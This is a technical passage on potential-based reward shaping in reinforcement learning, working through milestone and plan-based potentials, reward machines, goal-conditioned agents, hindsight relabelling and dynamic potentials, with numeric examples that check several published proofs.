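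If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, to −35, −25, −15 and −5, then by 5 to 0 at the goal. Every completed run earns 45 points of shaping reward, however long it takes. A one-off bonus of 10 per flag would also be harmless here, because every completed run would earn the same 40 points and a run that never finished would keep losing a point per step.

The potential doesn't change between flags, so it can't help the agent find the next one. Ng, Harada and Russell also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

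Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler count:

Φ(h) = η · c(h)

In this formula, h is the history of states the agent has visited, c(h) is the number of subgoals it has achieved, and η is a number the designer chooses. They obtained subgoals for their navigation tasks from ten people, none of them experts, on the grounds that it is easier to name a few useful intermediate states than to demonstrate a whole route. With γ = 0.9 and η = 10, the shaping rewards are:

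| Subgoals achieved so far | Step that achieves the next one | Any other step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

A step that achieves a subgoal always earns γη, or 9 points, more than a step that doesn't, even though the reward for each later subgoal is smaller. After ten subgoals, for example, achieving the next one earns −1, while any other step earns −10.

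Okudo and Yamada prove that shaping still preserves the optimal policy when the potential depends on the history, because the potentials still cancel in the telescoping sum. Their proof compares actions for a given history. Their pseudocode uses the history to compute the reward, but doesn't specify that the agent's values also depend on it. If the values don't, the mistake at X can occur wherever a route that has passed a subgoal meets one that hasn't.

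They also tried giving a high potential only to the subgoal states, which worked poorly. In the two-route task, that potential would preserve the optimal policy, but the agent would receive 0.9b for entering M and then a penalty of b for leaving it on the next step.

### Potentials from a plan

Counting milestones doesn't indicate the order in which the agent should reach them. Grześ and Kudenko (2008) note in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* that a potential equal to the number of flags collected draws the agent to the nearest flag, even if starting with another would shorten the whole route. They took the order from a plan instead.

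Their agent moved through a maze of rooms and halls containing six flags. An episode ended when it reached the goal, where the reward was proportional to the number of flags it had brought. The designers described the rooms, doors and flags in STRIPS, a planning language that specifies what each action requires and what it changes. A planner then produced a list of 16 actions, such as moving from one room to another or taking a flag. The potential of a state was its step number in this plan:

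Φ(s) = step(z)

where z is a simplified description of s that includes only the room and the flags collected. With seven rooms and halls and six flags, there are 7 × 2⁶ = 448 such descriptions.

States that aren't in the plan also need a potential. If it is zero, an agent that leaves the plan after step 6 immediately loses 6 points. That is a problem if the plan relies on a door that doesn't exist, because the agent has to leave the plan to get any further. Grześ and Kudenko therefore gave states outside the plan the potential of the last plan step the agent had reached. With their γ of 0.99, an agent that leaves the plan after step 6 then loses only 0.06 points.

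The same position with the same flags can then have different potentials, depending on how the agent got there. To limit this variation, the program stores the highest value that each off-plan description has received and uses that value from then on. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, class this as a dynamic potential, which needs a different proof from the one for fixed potentials.

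Grześ and Kudenko also tested plans with mistakes in them:

- In one test, the maze had a door that the planner didn't know about. This caused no trouble, because an agent that found the door jumped from step 6 of the plan to step 9 and earned extra shaping reward immediately.
- In another, the planner assumed a door that wasn't there. This was "destructive" for Sarsa, but DynaQ, which also learns a model of the maze and updates its values from simulated steps, came close to the best solution.
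- When the plan left out one of the flags, only DynaQ with the plan-based potential did better than the plan.

A fixed potential built from any of these plans would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it would not guarantee that an agent finds that policy. Even with a correct plan, Sarsa collected all six flags in only some runs. With the simple flag count as its potential, it never learned to collect them all.

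In the later study, Devlin and Kudenko used two agents and multiplied the step number by a scaling factor, ω. Each flag was worth 100, so the highest possible reward was 600. For a plan with nine steps, they set ω to 600/9, or about 67, which made the highest potential equal to the highest possible reward. The value of ω affects how closely an agent follows the plan early in training.

When the agents planned separately, each received a plan to collect all six flags, which they couldn't both carry out. Typically, one agent learned to go straight to the goal and left the flags to the other. Devlin and Kudenko describe that agent as opting out of its shaping reward, but its discounted shaping rewards added up to zero whether it followed the plan or not, because the potential was 0 both at the start of the plan and at the goal.

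Some designers accept a weaker guarantee to get more useful rewards from a plan. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* presents a method that preserves the agent's long-term behaviour but not strict optimality, and applies it to simulated robots handling objects.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a small diagram of a task's stages. Each stage is a state of the machine, and events such as getting coffee move the machine from one stage to the next. The agent's full state is the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the stage. The pair contains everything the reward depends on, so the task is an ordinary Markov decision process and the 1999 theorem applies.

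The machine can handle milestones in any order. If the robot has to deliver both coffee and mail, there is one stage for when it has neither, one for when it has only the coffee, one for when it has only the mail, and one for when it has both. Stages can also form loops, as in a task where the robot repeatedly patrols four locations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically by treating the machine as a tiny decision process of its own, in which the agent can choose any event at each step. In the coffee task, delivering the coffee earns 1, and the task ends early if the robot breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9, the best value v\* is 1 once the robot has coffee and 0.9 before that. They then set Φ = −v\*, so the potential is −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are:

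| Event | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| A step without coffee | 0.09 |
| Getting coffee | 0 |
| A step with coffee | 0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1 |

They describe the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 per step as an incentive to get coffee. But the robot earns nothing on the step when it gets the coffee, so getting coffee and then waiting forever is worth 0.9 from the start, the same as waiting forever without it. The minus sign in the potential is also unusual, since a good potential normally approximates the optimal value itself. By Wiewiora's equivalence, using this potential amounts to starting with lower Q-values in states where the robot has coffee.

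Breaking a decoration earns a large shaping reward immediately, much like stepping into the lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that giving bad endings a lower potential than good ones isn't an option, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential. With v\* as the potential instead of −v\*, breaking a decoration and delivering the coffee would both carry an immediate penalty.

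All these methods assume that the program can tell when the agent has reached a milestone. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles unreliable detection by keeping a probability for each stage of the machine and using the average potential. Suppose the potential is 0 without coffee and 10 with it. If a sensor reading raises the probability that the robot has coffee from 0 to 0.7, the potential rises to 7 and the robot earns 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If the next reading lowers the probability to 0.1, the potential falls to 1 and the robot loses 7 − 0.9 × 1 = 6.1. With a plain bonus for the first reading, the robot would have kept the whole reward even though it probably never had coffee.

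## Does the equivalence hold for goal-conditioned agents?

Wiewiora's equivalence holds for a goal-conditioned agent if the goal stays the same throughout each episode. If the goal changes during an episode, the shaping reward must use the old goal for the state the agent leaves and the new goal for the state it enters. If it uses the old goal for both, the agent can keep a bonus each time the goal changes, and the optimal policy may differ.

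### From one goal to many

The corridor is a goal-directed task, like those Wiewiora discusses, because the agent always has to reach G. The agent becomes goal-conditioned if the program chooses a square, or G, as the goal at the start of each episode and gives it that goal as an input. It then has to learn one policy that goes left or right depending on the goal.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual set-up, in which each goal has its own reward function and stays fixed for the whole episode. The agent's Q-values, Q(s, a, g), depend on the goal g as well as the state s and action a.

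A useful potential usually depends on the goal too, because square 3 may be close to the goal in one episode and far from it in another. We can write this potential as Φ(s, g). A simple choice is minus the number of steps from s to g.

### The adapted proof

The goal-conditioned version of Wiewiora's result comes from an appendix to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which Taiyi Wang and four colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The appendix compares two calculations. One includes shaping rewards and starts from zero:

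Q̃ₖ₊₁(s, a, g) = E[ r + γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) + γ maxₐ′ Q̃ₖ(s′, a′, g) ],  with Q̃₀(s, a, g) = 0

The other has no shaping rewards and starts from the potential:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a, g) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′, g) ],  with Q₀(s, a, g) = Φ(s, g)

The claim is that after any number of rounds k,

Q̃ₖ(s, a, g) = Qₖ(s, a, g) − Φ(s, g)

At the start, both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds after k rounds. We can then replace Q̃ₖ(s′, a′, g) in the first formula with Qₖ(s′, a′, g) − Φ(s′, g). As in Wiewiora's proof, the potential comes out of the maximum as −γΦ(s′, g), which cancels the +γΦ(s′, g) in the shaping reward. This leaves Qₖ₊₁(s, a, g) − Φ(s, g), so the claim also holds after k + 1 rounds. Therefore, for every state and goal, the same action has the highest value in both tables.

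The updates differ from Wiewiora's, though. The appendix uses value iteration, which recalculates every entry in each round and needs transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't have. Wiewiora's agents change one entry at a time, using the next state they reached.

Suppose an action leads from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 4 or a state with potential 0, each half the time, and there is no task reward. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5 for the learning agents, the first update gives these entries:

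| Update | With shaping, starting at zero | Without shaping, starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both next states | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| One experience, arriving at potential 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| One experience, arriving at potential 0 | −1 | 1 |

The gap is 2 in every row. The 2026 proof covers only the first row, but a learning agent produces one of the other two rows.

The stronger result for learning agents needs no new proof if we treat the pair (s, g) as the state. The potential is then an ordinary function of the state, so Wiewiora's two theorems and the 1999 theorem apply directly. Because the goal doesn't change within an episode, (s, g) always leads to a pair (s′, g), so a tabular goal-conditioned task is a collection of separate tasks, one for each goal.

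The appendix doesn't cover terminal states, which depend on the goal here. If reaching the goal ends the episode, square 3 is terminal only when it is the goal, so its potential must be zero for that goal but can be anything for the others. A potential equal to minus the distance to the goal meets this condition, because the distance is zero at the goal.

Most goal-conditioned agents use neural networks that share weights across goals. The equivalence can still hold if the designer adds Φ(s, g) to the network's output as a separate, fixed term, as in the single-goal case. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a similar identity for actor-critic agents, which train an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate values. If the critic's estimate with shaping is exactly V − Φ, shaping leaves the critic's error unchanged at every step. They also point out that the telescoping sum holds for every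 trajectory, so the guarantee covers policies that see only part of the state. This matters for a web agent, which sees a page but not the database behind it.

### When the subgoal changes during an episode

Many agents work through a list of subgoals, such as "get the key" and then "open the door". If the agent receives the current subgoal as an input, the pair now leads from (s, g) to (s′, g′), where g′ may be a new subgoal. The discounted change in potential is therefore

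γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

*Reward Machines* uses the same form, with the stage of the machine in place of the subgoal. The potential of a position changes with the subgoal, but the function Φ stays the same, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies such potentials as fixed shaping on a larger state.

It is easy to write γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) instead, because g was the active subgoal when the agent acted. Suppose the subgoal changes when the agent arrives in state s_t at time t. The step into s_t then contributes γᵗΦ(s_t, old), while the step out of it subtracts γᵗΦ(s_t, new). These don't cancel, so every switch leaves

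γᵗ[Φ(s_t, old) − Φ(s_t, new)]

A potential that measures progress toward the current subgoal is high when the agent has just completed one subgoal and low when it has just begun the next. The agent keeps the difference as a milestone bonus, because no later shaping reward subtracts it. This bonus can lead the agent to take a detour, as the plain one-off bonuses in the previous section can.

Switching subgoals can also leave a penalty. Suppose a subgoal with a potential of 0.2 is going badly, and the planner replaces it with an easier one whose potential is 0.7. The switch leaves a penalty of 0.5 before discounting, which gives the agent a reason to avoid a change of plan that might have helped it.

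Even with the correct shaping term, an agent that chooses its own subgoals could gain by picking a first subgoal with a low potential. This is because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀, g₀) from the return, which is a constant only if the agent can't influence g₀. The designer can remove this incentive by adding Φ(s₀, g₀) to the agent's reward when it picks the first subgoal, which cancels the subtraction.

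### A guarantee that fails at the switch

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use the old subgoal for both potentials in the shaping reward. A language model writes a plan of subgoals and scores the agent's progress toward the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is c times this score, where c is a positive number the designer chooses. The agent receives both the state and the current subgoal, and a separate check determines when to move on to the next one.

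Their Proposition 4.1 states that this shaping preserves optimality for any bounded potential and any rule for changing subgoals that depends on the state and current subgoal. They claim in the proof that the shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(s₀, g₀) plus a term that vanishes. That is true if the subgoal never changes, but their definition of the task allows it to change at every step. Their algorithm also computes the shaping reward with the old subgoal before checking whether to advance, so the mistake isn't just in the notation.

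A task with three states refutes the proposition. An agent starts in S and can step straight to G, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can also step to m for no reward and then to G for 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 and the route through m is worth 0.9.

Suppose the agent's first subgoal is "reach m" and its second is "reach G", and it switches when it arrives at m. Let Φ(m, "reach m") be 1 and every other potential be 0. The potential is bounded and is zero at the terminal state, so mishandling the end of the episode can't explain the result.

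| Route | Task reward alone | Old subgoal on both sides | New subgoal on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S to m to G | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If both potentials in the shaping term use the old subgoal, the step into m earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the next step, the active subgoal is "reach G", for which m has a potential of 0, so leaving m subtracts nothing. The agent gets 0.9 from shaping and 0.9 from the task, which gives the worse route the higher return. A smaller potential may not fix this. If m's potential under the old subgoal is c, the detour still has the higher shaped return whenever 0.9 + 0.9c is more than 1, or c is above about 0.11.

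Hounwanou and colleagues checked the proposition numerically on a task with three states in a row, where the agent can either move forward or return to the start with a penalty of 0.1. The best of the four deterministic policies stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. But the task has no subgoals that change, so the check tests the ordinary 1999 theorem and couldn't reveal the problem.

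The check also seems to leave a nonzero potential at the terminal state. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper reports a shaped value of 0.71 for the best policy, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the terminal state's potential discounted over two steps. If the terminal state's potential were −3 and the others were 0, finishing would have a shaped value of −1.53, while moving between the first two states forever would have a shaped value of about −0.47. The optimal policy would then change even without a switch of subgoal. The proposition's infinite-horizon model rules this out, but a program that stops at the terminal state needs a potential of zero there.

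Their training experiment doesn't test the claim either. They turned shaping off because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent also didn't advance to a second subgoal in any of its three runs. The model wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", while the completion check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door".

In a separate test on 20 grid-world tasks, the planner's plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in plans written by people. About 5 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the human version. In practice, the agent could therefore earn the uncorrected shaping reward for a detour to each unnecessary subgoal.

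Replanning could let the agent collect these bonuses indefinitely. The design allows the planner to rewrite the remaining subgoals at regular intervals or when the agent makes no progress. Suppose the planner keeps adding easy subgoals, the agent completes one every ten steps, and each switch to a new subgoal leaves a bonus of 1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from continuing forever is about 9.5, compared with a task reward of 1 for finishing.

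### A potential that rewards finished subgoals

Replacing g with g′ in the first term restores the guarantee, but the shaping can then penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. Suppose the agent has a score of 0.9 on its current subgoal, completes it, and begins the next one with a score of 0.1. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.81. In the three-state task, the corrected shaping gives no reward for reaching m.

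The designer can avoid this by adding the number of completed subgoals to the score:

Φ = completed subgoals + score on the current subgoal

In the example, the potential now rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.09. In the three-state task, the step into m earns 0.9, and the last step subtracts 1, or 0.9 after discounting. The agent gets an early signal for reaching m, but the two routes are still worth 1 and 0.9. The count of completed subgoals must be part of the state, for the same reason that a milestone record must be.

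### Giving old experience a new goal

Goal-conditioned agents often learn from a failed episode by replaying it with a different goal, a method Andrychowicz and colleagues call hindsight experience replay. If an agent aims for one square and ends up in another, the program stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the square the agent reached as the goal. The second copy is a success, so the agent can learn from it.

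Relabelling works because the goal affects the agent's choice of actions but not what those actions do. In one test, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with the same penalty on every step until it succeeded. It solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

Changing the goal also changes the reward, so the program has to be able to calculate the reward for any goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of relabelling. With shaping, the program also needs the potential for any goal, and it has to calculate

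γΦ(s′, g_new) − Φ(s, g_new)

Suppose the corridor agent is heading for G, steps left from square 2 to square 1, and runs out of time. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the shaping reward for G is 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. If square 1 becomes the new goal, the same step should earn 0 + 1 = 1. A program that changes the goal but keeps the stored shaping reward therefore penalizes the agent for reaching the new goal.

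The old shaping rewards can also bring back the looping problem. A competent agent usually moves toward its goal, so most stored steps, whether left or right, were toward the goal of their episode. A step toward a goal d steps away earns 0.9 + 0.1d, which is at least 1. After relabelling, steps in both directions would still have these positive rewards. The agent could then expect to gain reward by walking back and forth, as it could if progress earned a bonus and moving away had no matching penalty.

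Changing the goal in only one of the two potentials doesn't work either, because the potentials along the relabelled trajectory no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about replaying experience after the potential itself has changed.

Wiewiora's equivalence offers a simpler method, in which the agent adds Φ(s, g) to its network's output instead of receiving shaping rewards. The program then only has to relabel the goal and the task reward. The agent looks up the potential for the new goal whenever it uses the experience, so it can't use a shaping reward from the old goal.

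When the subgoal can change during a step, the program also has to work out the next subgoal. A method in *Reward Machines* does this. After every step, it creates one experience for each stage of the machine, as if the agent had been in that stage when it acted. Suppose a robot that already has coffee passes the coffee station. It has coffee before and after the step in the real experience, but only afterwards in the one invented for the stage without coffee. With potentials of −0.9 without coffee and −1 with it, the shaping reward is 0.1 for the real experience and 0 for the invented one. If the program used the old stage for both potentials, the invented experience would get 0.09 instead.

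The shaped and initialised agents remain equivalent when they learn from relabelled experience, because Wiewiora's first theorem holds for any sequence of experiences. But both agents can learn the wrong values. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the program always replaces the original goal with the state the agent reached. In the relabelled data, the action always reaches A when A is the goal, although its true chance of reaching A is one half. Creating an experience for every stage avoids this error, because the choice of stages doesn't depend on the outcome. Hindsight replay also keeps the original goals, which reduces the error.

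Andrychowicz and colleagues tried denser rewards based on the distance between an object and its target, but their agents learned none of the robot tasks with these rewards, with or without relabelling. They replaced the task reward with the distance-based one instead of adding to it, and their formula had no discount, so the experiment didn't test potential-based shaping. They suggest that the agent may have failed because a penalty for moving the object the wrong way taught it not to touch the object.

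### Shaping toward a final goal

A potential can use subgoals without making them an input to the agent. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, give a planner the current state and the final goal and count the subgoals in the plan it returns. The potential is minus this count:

Φ(s, g) = −C(s, g)

The planner may produce different subgoals as the agent moves, but the potential always refers to the same final goal, so a change of subgoal needs no special handling. Hindsight relabelling only requires new plans for the new goal. The agent doesn't need the planner after training.

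The shaping rewards were correct, with a discount and a potential of zero at terminal states, but the shaped agents still did worse than unshaped agents in most of the five simulated environments. In three of these, falling over ended the episode.

We can see the difficulty by supposing that ten subgoals remain and γ = 0.99. The agent earns nothing from the task unless it reaches the goal, which is worth 1:

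| Behaviour | Shaping reward on the next step | Discounted shaping total | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls over immediately | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Never makes progress | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Completes a subgoal now, reaches the goal on step 100 | 1.09 | 10 | 0.37 |

With this potential, the total shaping reward over a complete trajectory is C(s₀, g), or 10 in the example, not zero as Serris and colleagues write. Every behaviour gets the same total, but an agent that falls over receives it all at once, as does one that steps into the lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. The agent has to learn that a return of 10.37 is better than a return of 10 before it has much experience of reaching the goal.

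They also tested a version without the guarantee. It uses the undiscounted difference C(s, g) − C(s′, g) and doesn't set the potential to zero at terminal states, so the agent gets no automatic reward for falling. This version reached success rates near 100% on two navigation tasks and outperformed every other method on two walking and hopping tasks. It was less successful with a four-legged robot in a maze. Because the two versions differ in both the discount and the terminal rule, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

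The paper's own method rewards the agent once for reaching each subgoal, and its critic estimates each subgoal's value separately. The method had the best average across the five environments. It never subtracts these rewards later, so it changes the objective instead of shaping the original task with a potential.

Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, also adds rewards at intermediate states. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The method uses a separate value estimate to find states in those trajectories that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal, and adds reward only at those states. It did better on average than the same learning algorithm without these rewards.

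Zhang's argument for the extra rewards also explains a limit of potential-based shaping, which can't increase the difference in value between two actions in the same state. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and γ = 0.99. Wasting a step lowers the discounted return by about 0.90 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.007 when it is 500 steps away. A small error in the agent's value estimates can hide a difference that small. A potential can give the agent better starting values, but it lowers the true value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the difference remains 0.007. Rewards that the agent keeps can increase the difference, at the risk of favouring the wrong action.

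## What if the potential depends on actions, on time or on other variables?

A potential that depends only on the state can't express advice about actions, such as "move right". *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) lets the potential depend on the action as well. Later researchers let it change during training or depend on the agent's whole history. Each of these changes can preserve the optimal policy, but only under its own condition.

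### Look-ahead advice

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan describe two ways to turn a potential Φ(s, a) into a shaping reward. Look-ahead advice uses the action the agent takes next, a′:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The program can compute this reward only after the agent has chosen a′. The potentials along a trajectory cancel as before, except for the first one, which now belongs to a state and an action. For any policy π, therefore,

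Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Each action now loses its own potential, so the action that the designer recommends loses the most. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives moving right a potential of 25 in every numbered square and moving left a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values become:

| Square | Right, task reward | Left, task reward | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
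| 1 | 70.19 | 62.17 | 45.19 | 62.17 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 62.17 | 54.1 | 62.17 |
| 3 | 89 | 70.19 | 64 | 70.19 |
| 4 | 100 | 79.1 | 75 | 79.1 |

An agent that picks the highest shaped value goes left everywhere, even though the advice was correct. To choose properly, it has to add the potential back and pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

The Q-learning update needs the same correction, so a′ must be the action with the highest corrected value in s′. The error is then

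r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′, a′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) ]

An agent that has no shaping and keeps Q + Φ in its table has this same error. Look-ahead advice with the corrected choice rule is therefore equivalent to starting each entry Φ(s, a) higher. Both agents compare the same numbers when choosing actions, so the equivalence doesn't require an advantage-based policy. A designer with a table could skip the shaping reward and start the entries for moving right 25 points above those for moving left.

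Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the rewards can look confusing. Suppose an expert wants to encourage one action in one state, and gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. Without discounting, taking the action earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. This reward by itself discourages the action, so the encouragement has to come from the corrected choice rule.

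### Look-back advice

The other method compares the agent's current action with its previous one:

F = Φ(s_t, a_t) − γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The agent receives the potential of an action when it takes it and loses that potential one step later, divided by γ to offset the discount. A recommended step gains the agent 25 immediately, and on the next step it loses 25/0.9, or about 27.8. From any point onward, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). This total depends only on the previous action, which the agent can no longer change, so it is the same for every action available now and the agent can compare its Q-values without a correction.

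Look-back advice is an ordinary state potential if the state includes the previous state and action. If this larger state has the potential γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), the discounted change in potential is the formula above. The 1999 theorem and the equivalence with initial Q-values then both apply. The terminal rule applies too, so the last step must subtract the previous potential without adding a new one. If the agent's table leaves out the previous state and action, the agent can misjudge how much is still to be subtracted, as the agent with only one row for X did in the milestone example.

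*Principled Methods* gives theoretical and experimental reasons for choosing between look-ahead and look-back advice, though Harutyunyan and colleagues describe its theory as covering look-ahead advice. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) extends both to actor-critic agents. With look-ahead advice, the actor's update must add Φ(s, a) back, or its estimate of how to improve the policy will be biased. With look-back advice, adding that term doesn't change the expected update.

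### Potentials that change during training

A designer may learn more about a task while the agent is training, or a program may estimate the potential from data. Devlin and Kudenko allow for this by adding time to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The program evaluates a state's potential once, on arrival, and uses the same number when the agent leaves.

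Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent arrives in a state with potential 4, which rises to 6 before it leaves. Arriving adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the return. If the program reuses the stored value of 4 when the agent leaves one step later, it subtracts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the two terms cancel. If it looked the potential up again, it would subtract 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent would lose 1.8 for passing through the state. Computing the state's potential from one subgoal on arrival and another on departure causes the same kind of mismatch.

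With consistent potentials, the shaping rewards again add up to −Φ(s₀, t₀), as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits or the episode ends with a potential of zero.

Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never converge. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without shaping. This contradicted an earlier claim that an agent's policy can't converge until the potential has.

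The test is milder than it sounds, though, because the agent in effect learned from a fixed potential with a lot of noise. The random potentials average 25 in every state in the first version and half the distance to the goal in the second, and with a learning rate of 0.05, the agent averages over many visits.

A drifting potential can cause errors that don't average out so easily, because the agent's table doesn't include time. Suppose left and right both end the episode with a reward of 10. The agent tries left when the state's potential is 0 and right when it is 5. It records 10 for left and 5 for right, and prefers left until it tries right again under a lower potential. Devlin and Kudenko expect such differences to be temporary for a single agent.

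*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* limits the theorem's guarantee to cases where the state includes whatever the potential depends on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding a clock to the state is enough. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates, invariance in the original task "should not be claimed". The shaping rewards along each trajectory still cancel, but the reward for a step also depends on the agent's current estimates, so Q-learning has no fixed shaped task to converge on.

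*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the more generous reading. It cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to argue that a potential can be improved throughout training without biasing the agent toward suboptimal policies.

Replaying stored experience can mix old and new potentials. Suppose a program stored a step from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 4, for a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, and both potentials have since doubled. Updating both gives 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, which is ordinary shaping with the new potential. Updating only the second gives 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, which is wrong for both the old potential and the new one. Even when both are updated, the agent faces a series of different shaped tasks as the potential changes, and the theorem doesn't cover how well an agent learns from such a series.

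### Why no starting table is enough

When the potential of s′ rose from 4 to 6 in the earlier example, the errors were 3.4 for the shaped learner L and 1.6 for the initialised learner L′. With a learning rate of 0.5, their entries for the move become 1.7 and 2.8, a gap of 1.1. The gap for every other action in s is still 2, so the move's value relative to those actions is now 0.9 higher in L than in L′.

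No other starting table would solve this, because the designer can't know the later changes when training begins. Resetting the table after each change would erase what the agent has learned. The separate term described earlier still works if the program keeps it up to date and the agent uses f(s, a) + Φ(s, t). This agent's errors then match those of the shaped agent at each step. But this is no longer an initialisation, because the designer keeps supplying information during training.

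The difference in exploration can be permanent when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko trained two agents on a coordination game with final rewards of 10, 5 and −10. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random, changing potentials, they learned it more often, and they never settled on the outcome worth −10, which isn't an equilibrium.

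### Turning any advice into a potential

Experts find it easier to say "reward moves to the right" than to invent a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any advice reward A(s, a) into a potential automatically. Their agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), alongside its Q-values, using the advice with its sign reversed. Once this table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

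Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is look-ahead advice, so on average the agent receives the expert's reward in a form that appears to be potential-based. While the table is still changing, the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).

Look-ahead advice requires the agent to add the potential back when choosing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only has to add the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so it would need no correction if the second table starts at zero.

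On the 20 × 20 grid where direct advice had led the agent to loop, the agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice. On the pole-balancing task, it learned reliably after about 30 episodes, sooner than the four alternatives tested.

### The step that fails

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake, which they explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Harutyunyan is one of the paper's authors. The shaping rewards from the start of training do add up to −Φ₀(s₀, a₀). The 2015 proof then uses Φ₀ as the correction for every state and action, as if each were the first one the agent visited. But an agent choosing at time t has to consider the rewards from that point onward:

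Σₖ γᵏ [ γΦₜ₊ₖ₊₁(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁, aₜ₊ₖ₊₁) − Φₜ₊ₖ(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) ] = −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum starts at k = 0, so the remaining term is the current potential. The second table has changed by then, so starting it at zero doesn't remove the need for a correction.

Once Φ has converged, it equals minus the discounted total of future advice. Subtracting it from the Q-values adds that advice to the task's return, so the agent maximises R + A, just as it would if the designer had added the advice directly to the reward.

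Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated this on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and an expert who gives 1 for every move away from the goal. Consider an agent next to the goal that either finishes or steps away once, comes back and then finishes:

| Choice | Task value | Settled Φ | Shaped value | Shaped value + Φ₀ | Shaped value + Φₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
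| Step away first | 0.09 | −1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

With Φ₀ = 0, the agent prefers to step away. In 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added Φₜ did.

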